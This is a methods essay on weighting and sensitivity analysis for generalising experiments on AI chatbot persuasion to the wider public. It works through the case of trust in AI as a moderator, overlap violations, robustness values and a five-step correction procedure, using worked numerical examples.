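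Weighting for sex and education as well as age helps only as far as they predict trust within age groups. More generally, Huang notes that an omitted trait causes bias through the imbalance that remains after weighting for the others. If age, sex and education together accounted for the whole difference in trust between the panel and the public, researchers would not need to ask about trust.

In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues tested 19 characteristics as possible moderators. A census could supply population figures for about six (age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and area), but not for political involvement or trust in AI, the most important moderator there. Census weights would have been more useful in Poland, where age was the most important moderator.

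Correcting for one attitude but not another can also make the estimate worse. People who are more involved in politics tended to move less in those experiments. Suppose their share of a panel is 20 percentage points higher than their share of the population, and they move by 2 points less than others. This makes the estimate 0.4 points too low, while the surplus of trusting people makes it 1.2 points too high. If the two errors simply add, the estimate is 0.8 points too high overall. A researcher who weighted only for political involvement, which election surveys commonly measure, would raise the error to 1.2 points. Huang notes that adjusting for some of the relevant traits is usually better than adjusting for none, but persuasion researchers could easily run into this exception.

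### Finding out how much the public trusts AI

Population figures for attitudes have to come from another survey, preferably of a probability sample, that asks about trust in the same words and on the same scale as the experiment. A poll that offered four possible answers to a question about trust in AI summaries in search results would not match the British experiments' 0–100 question about technologies like ChatGPT. If no suitable survey exists, researchers can pay to add their question to a probability panel's survey.

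That survey needn't be large. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of a 30% share is about 1.4 percentage points, and an error of that size would change the estimated effect by only 0.04 points. Bias is a bigger risk, because people who distrust AI may also avoid surveys. If the survey found 30% when the true share was 20%, the corrected effect would be 2.9 instead of 2.6. The survey should also be recent, since trust in a new technology can change within months.

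When researchers know how much their participants trust AI but not how much the population does, they can calculate the effect for a range of plausible values. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes methods for this situation and says it is common in medicine, because trials collect more information than population data contain. In the example, the population effect is 2 + 3 × the share who trust AI. If that share is between 20% and 50%, the effect is between 2.6 and 3.5 points, so even this rough range is enough to rule out the uncorrected estimate of 4.1.

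Measuring trust only after the conversation can badly distort the correction. Suppose 500 people talk with the AI. The 350 who trusted AI beforehand move by 5 points. Of the other 150, 50 move by 6 points and 100 don't move, for an average of 2. The conversation impresses the 50, so they say afterwards that they trust AI. The group recorded as trusting AI now has 400 people, who moved by an average of 5.1 points, and the group recorded as distrusting it has 100, who didn't move. If 30% of the population trusts AI, the weighted effect appears to be 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.7 × 0, or about 1.5 points, when the right answer is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2, or 2.9. (This assumes that the two groups would have held the same opinions on the policy without the conversation.) The population figure for trust also describes people who haven't just talked with a persuasive chatbot, so only trust measured beforehand is comparable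 with it.

### People whom no weight can represent

Weighting multiplies the answers of people in the study, so it can't supply answers for a type of person the study never includes. Statisticians call this absence an overlap violation, and *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) shows that the resulting bias depends partly on how much of the population is missing.

Suppose half of the distrustful people, or 35% of the population, would never take part in any study. The experiment covers the 30% who trust AI and the other 35% who don't, so

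population effect = 0.3 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × (effect on people who never take part) = 2.2 + 0.35 × (effect on people who never take part)

If the effect on people who never take part is between 0 and 2 points, the population effect is between 2.2 and 2.9, so the study's raw figure of 4.1 is 41% to 86% too high. If these people resented being argued with and moved a point in the opposite direction, the population effect would be 1.85. Nothing in the experiment rules this out, so researchers have to defend the range they choose. They also have to estimate how many people never take part, perhaps from refusals in a probability panel, though people who refuse one survey may accept another.

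A trait nobody measured is harder to correct for because researchers may not know that it is a problem. Miratrix and colleagues warn that if only people susceptible to a treatment join a study, the estimate for the population will be too high, and the measured traits may not reveal this. The same concern applies to persuasion studies if the people who join are more willing to be persuaded. Suppose that participants in both the trusting and the distrustful groups respond twice as strongly as similar people outside the study. Even with perfect weights for trust, the weighted estimate would still be 2.9, while the effect on people outside the study would be 1.45.

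Weighting also deals only with who took part. Egami and Hartman note that an experiment can also differ from the situation researchers care about in its treatment, outcome and setting. Even a perfectly weighted study of a seven-minute paid conversation doesn't measure the effect of a five-line exchange by text message, and a change on a 100-point scale is a different outcome from a vote. Nor can weighting make a British estimate apply to Poland if the effect depends on something about the country that was the same for every participant.

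### How strong a missing trait would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how far an estimate would change if researchers had left out an important trait. The earlier rule for trust in AI, which multiplied a surplus by a difference in response, also works for a trait nobody measured. Under a simple linear model, *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) shows that

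bias = moderation strength × moderator imbalance

where the imbalance is whatever remains after weighting for everything else. If people who are open to persuasion move by 4 points more than others, and the weighted sample still has 25 percentage points too many of them, the bias is 1 point and the estimate of 2.9 should be 1.9.

Huang derives a result that doesn't need the linear model. It compares the weights researchers used with the ideal weights they would have used if they had measured the missing trait. The gap between the two is each participant's weighting error, and

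bias = correlation between weighting errors and effects × standard deviation of weighting errors × standard deviation of effects

In the trust example without weights, everyone got a weight of 1 but should have had 0.43 or 2.33. The correlation is 1 because the people with too much weight are exactly those who respond most. The standard deviation is 0.87 for the errors in the weights and 1.37 for the responses, and multiplying them gives the same 1.2 points as before. If everyone responded equally, the standard deviation of the responses would be zero, and mistakes in the weights would not bias the estimate.

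Huang then uses a *robustness value*, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strong a missing trait would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. Suppose researchers have weighted for trust and got an estimate of 2.9 points. They can't observe how much effects vary between individuals, but they think the standard deviation is at most 10 points. The robustness value is then 0.28, which means that the weighting errors from the missing trait would have to account for 28% of the variation in the ideal weights and 28% of the variation in individual effects. To halve the estimate, 15% of each would be enough. The 15% figure is more useful here because few people doubt that AI can persuade someone, and the dispute is about how much.

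Whether 15% is a lot depends on the trait, so Huang compares missing traits with measured ones. In the job-training example, the robustness value is 0.41. To reduce the estimated gain in earnings to zero, a missing trait would have to be nearly three times as strong as age, or more than twice as strong as whether a woman was Black. For persuasion, the natural comparison is trust in AI. Leaving it out causes a bias of 1.2 points, so a missing trait would need to cause about 2.4 times as much bias to reduce the 2.9-point estimate to zero.

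Andrews and Oster (2017), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, likewise use selection on measured traits to judge selection on unmeasured ones. If unmeasured traits caused half as much bias as trust, in the same direction, the estimate would fall to 2.3 points, and if they caused as much it would fall to 1.7. This is a sensible way to discuss openness to persuasion, because the question becomes whether volunteers are more unusual in their openness than in their trust of machines, rather than whether they are unusual at all.

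Devaux and Egami's method needs no population data. It measures how different a population would have to be from the sample for the average effect there to be zero. The software package *exr* calculates this measure, which also runs from 0 to 1, and gives benchmarks of 0.14 for probability surveys and 0.57 for samples from Mechanical Turk. In the package's example, the result is 0.35, which would be high enough for a probability survey but too low for a Mechanical Turk study. The population with no effect would differ only slightly from the sample, with an average age of 23.0 instead of 24.5 and 9.8 years of education instead of 10.3. Once the package allows for statistical uncertainty, the measure falls to zero.

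Researchers can apply the same idea to a claim about the size of an effect. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) proposes reporting, alongside the estimate and its standard error, the smallest change in the population's make-up that would overturn the claim. If researchers used the figures in the trust example to claim that AI moves people by more than 3 points, the claim would fail in any population where fewer than a third of people trust AI.

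A high score on these measures can be misleading when a sample is very uniform. Both groups in the trust example move towards the AI's position, so no mixture of them could give an effect below 2 points, and the direction of the effect looks secure. It would look just as secure in a study of 1,000 AI enthusiasts who all moved by 5 points, because the calculation, like the study, leaves out people whose views might not move at all. *Overlap violations in external validity* explains that a uniform sample seems robust because it can only represent a narrow range of populations.

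Few researchers run these checks. Egami and Hartman found that 11% of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* between 2015 and 2019 formally analysed whether their results would generalise. In medicine, *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) recommends sensitivity analysis but finds that applied researchers have not widely adopted it.

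### The case against routine weighting

Miratrix and colleagues argue that many survey experiments should be analysed without weights. They examined 92 comparisons from seven YouGov surveys, mostly about party politics, with Democrats and Republicans analysed separately. Using YouGov's weights raised the standard error by 32% on average and reduced the number of statistically significant effects from 65 to 52. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the weighted and unweighted estimates differed by more than chance.

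Their simulations show the trade-off between bias and precision. When the treatment affected everyone equally, weighted and unweighted estimates were both right on average, but the standard error was 3.4 with weights and 2.6 without. When the treatment had the largest effect on the people most likely to take part, the unweighted estimates averaged 40.4, compared with a population effect of 32.6, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 30% of the time.

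In the trust example, the better choice depends on the study's size. The typical total error in the table combines the standard error with the 1.2-point bias.

| Participants | Total error without weights | Total error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.15 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 0.53 |

With fewer than about 850 participants, weighting adds more error through lost precision than it removes by correcting bias, even though the weights are exactly right. Large studies of AI persuasion have many thousands of participants, so the loss of precision is small enough to accept.

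There are other reasons not to apply the YouGov finding to these studies. YouGov works to make its samples representative before any weighting, and Miratrix and colleagues themselves call conclusions about a population from convenience samples "rather tenuous". YouGov's weights weren't designed around trust in AI, and as the age example shows, the wrong weights can leave an estimate unchanged and still biased. Agreement between weighted and unweighted figures is reassuring only if the weights include the traits that matter. Splitting the data by party before the comparison also removed one large source of variation.

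Miratrix and colleagues recommend that researchers first use the unweighted sample to test whether a message has any effect, because this gives them the best chance of detecting one. Researchers should then use weights to estimate the size of the effect in the population, and treat a large difference between the two estimates as a reason to look for moderators and to question the weights. They should commit to this plan before seeing the data so that they can't pick whichever estimate they prefer.

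### A correction in five steps

1. Name the population. "British adults" and "British adults who use a chatbot every week" need different weights and may have quite different effects. For a claim about one campaign, the population may be the voters on its contact list.

2. Measure the moderators before the conversation, including trust in AI, political involvement and initial support for the policy, and find population figures for each from a survey that used the same questions. Openness to changing one's mind belongs on the list too, if researchers can agree on a way to ask about it.

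3. Weight the sample, preferably with the combined estimator. Report the unweighted estimate, the weighted one and the effective sample size together. In the trust example these are 4.1 points, 2.9 points and 568 people. If several studies have tested the same message, researchers can pool them, and *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) extends Huang's method to that case.

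4. Bound the result for people who never take part and for traits nobody measured. The first adjustment gives 2.2 to 2.9 points in the example. If unmeasured traits also overstated the effect by up to 0.6 points, the range would widen to 1.6 to 2.9, before adding the uncertainty due to chance.

5. Work out the reach separately, and use the effect among the people reached. Multiplying the population effect by the reach can count the same distrust twice. Suppose a campaign offers everyone a conversation, and 4% of people who trust AI accept, compared with 1% of those who don't. It reaches 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9% of the population. Most of those reached trust AI, so they move by (1.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 2) / 1.9 ≈ 3.9 points on average, and opinion across the population shifts by about 0.074 points before any of the effect fades. Multiplying 1.9% by the population effect of 2.9 would give 0.055,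 which is a quarter too low, because distrustful people have already reduced the reach by refusing and then reduce the effect of conversations they never had. The uncorrected 4.1 would give 0.078, which happens to be closer, since in this example the campaign's audience resembles the study's volunteers more than it resembles the public.
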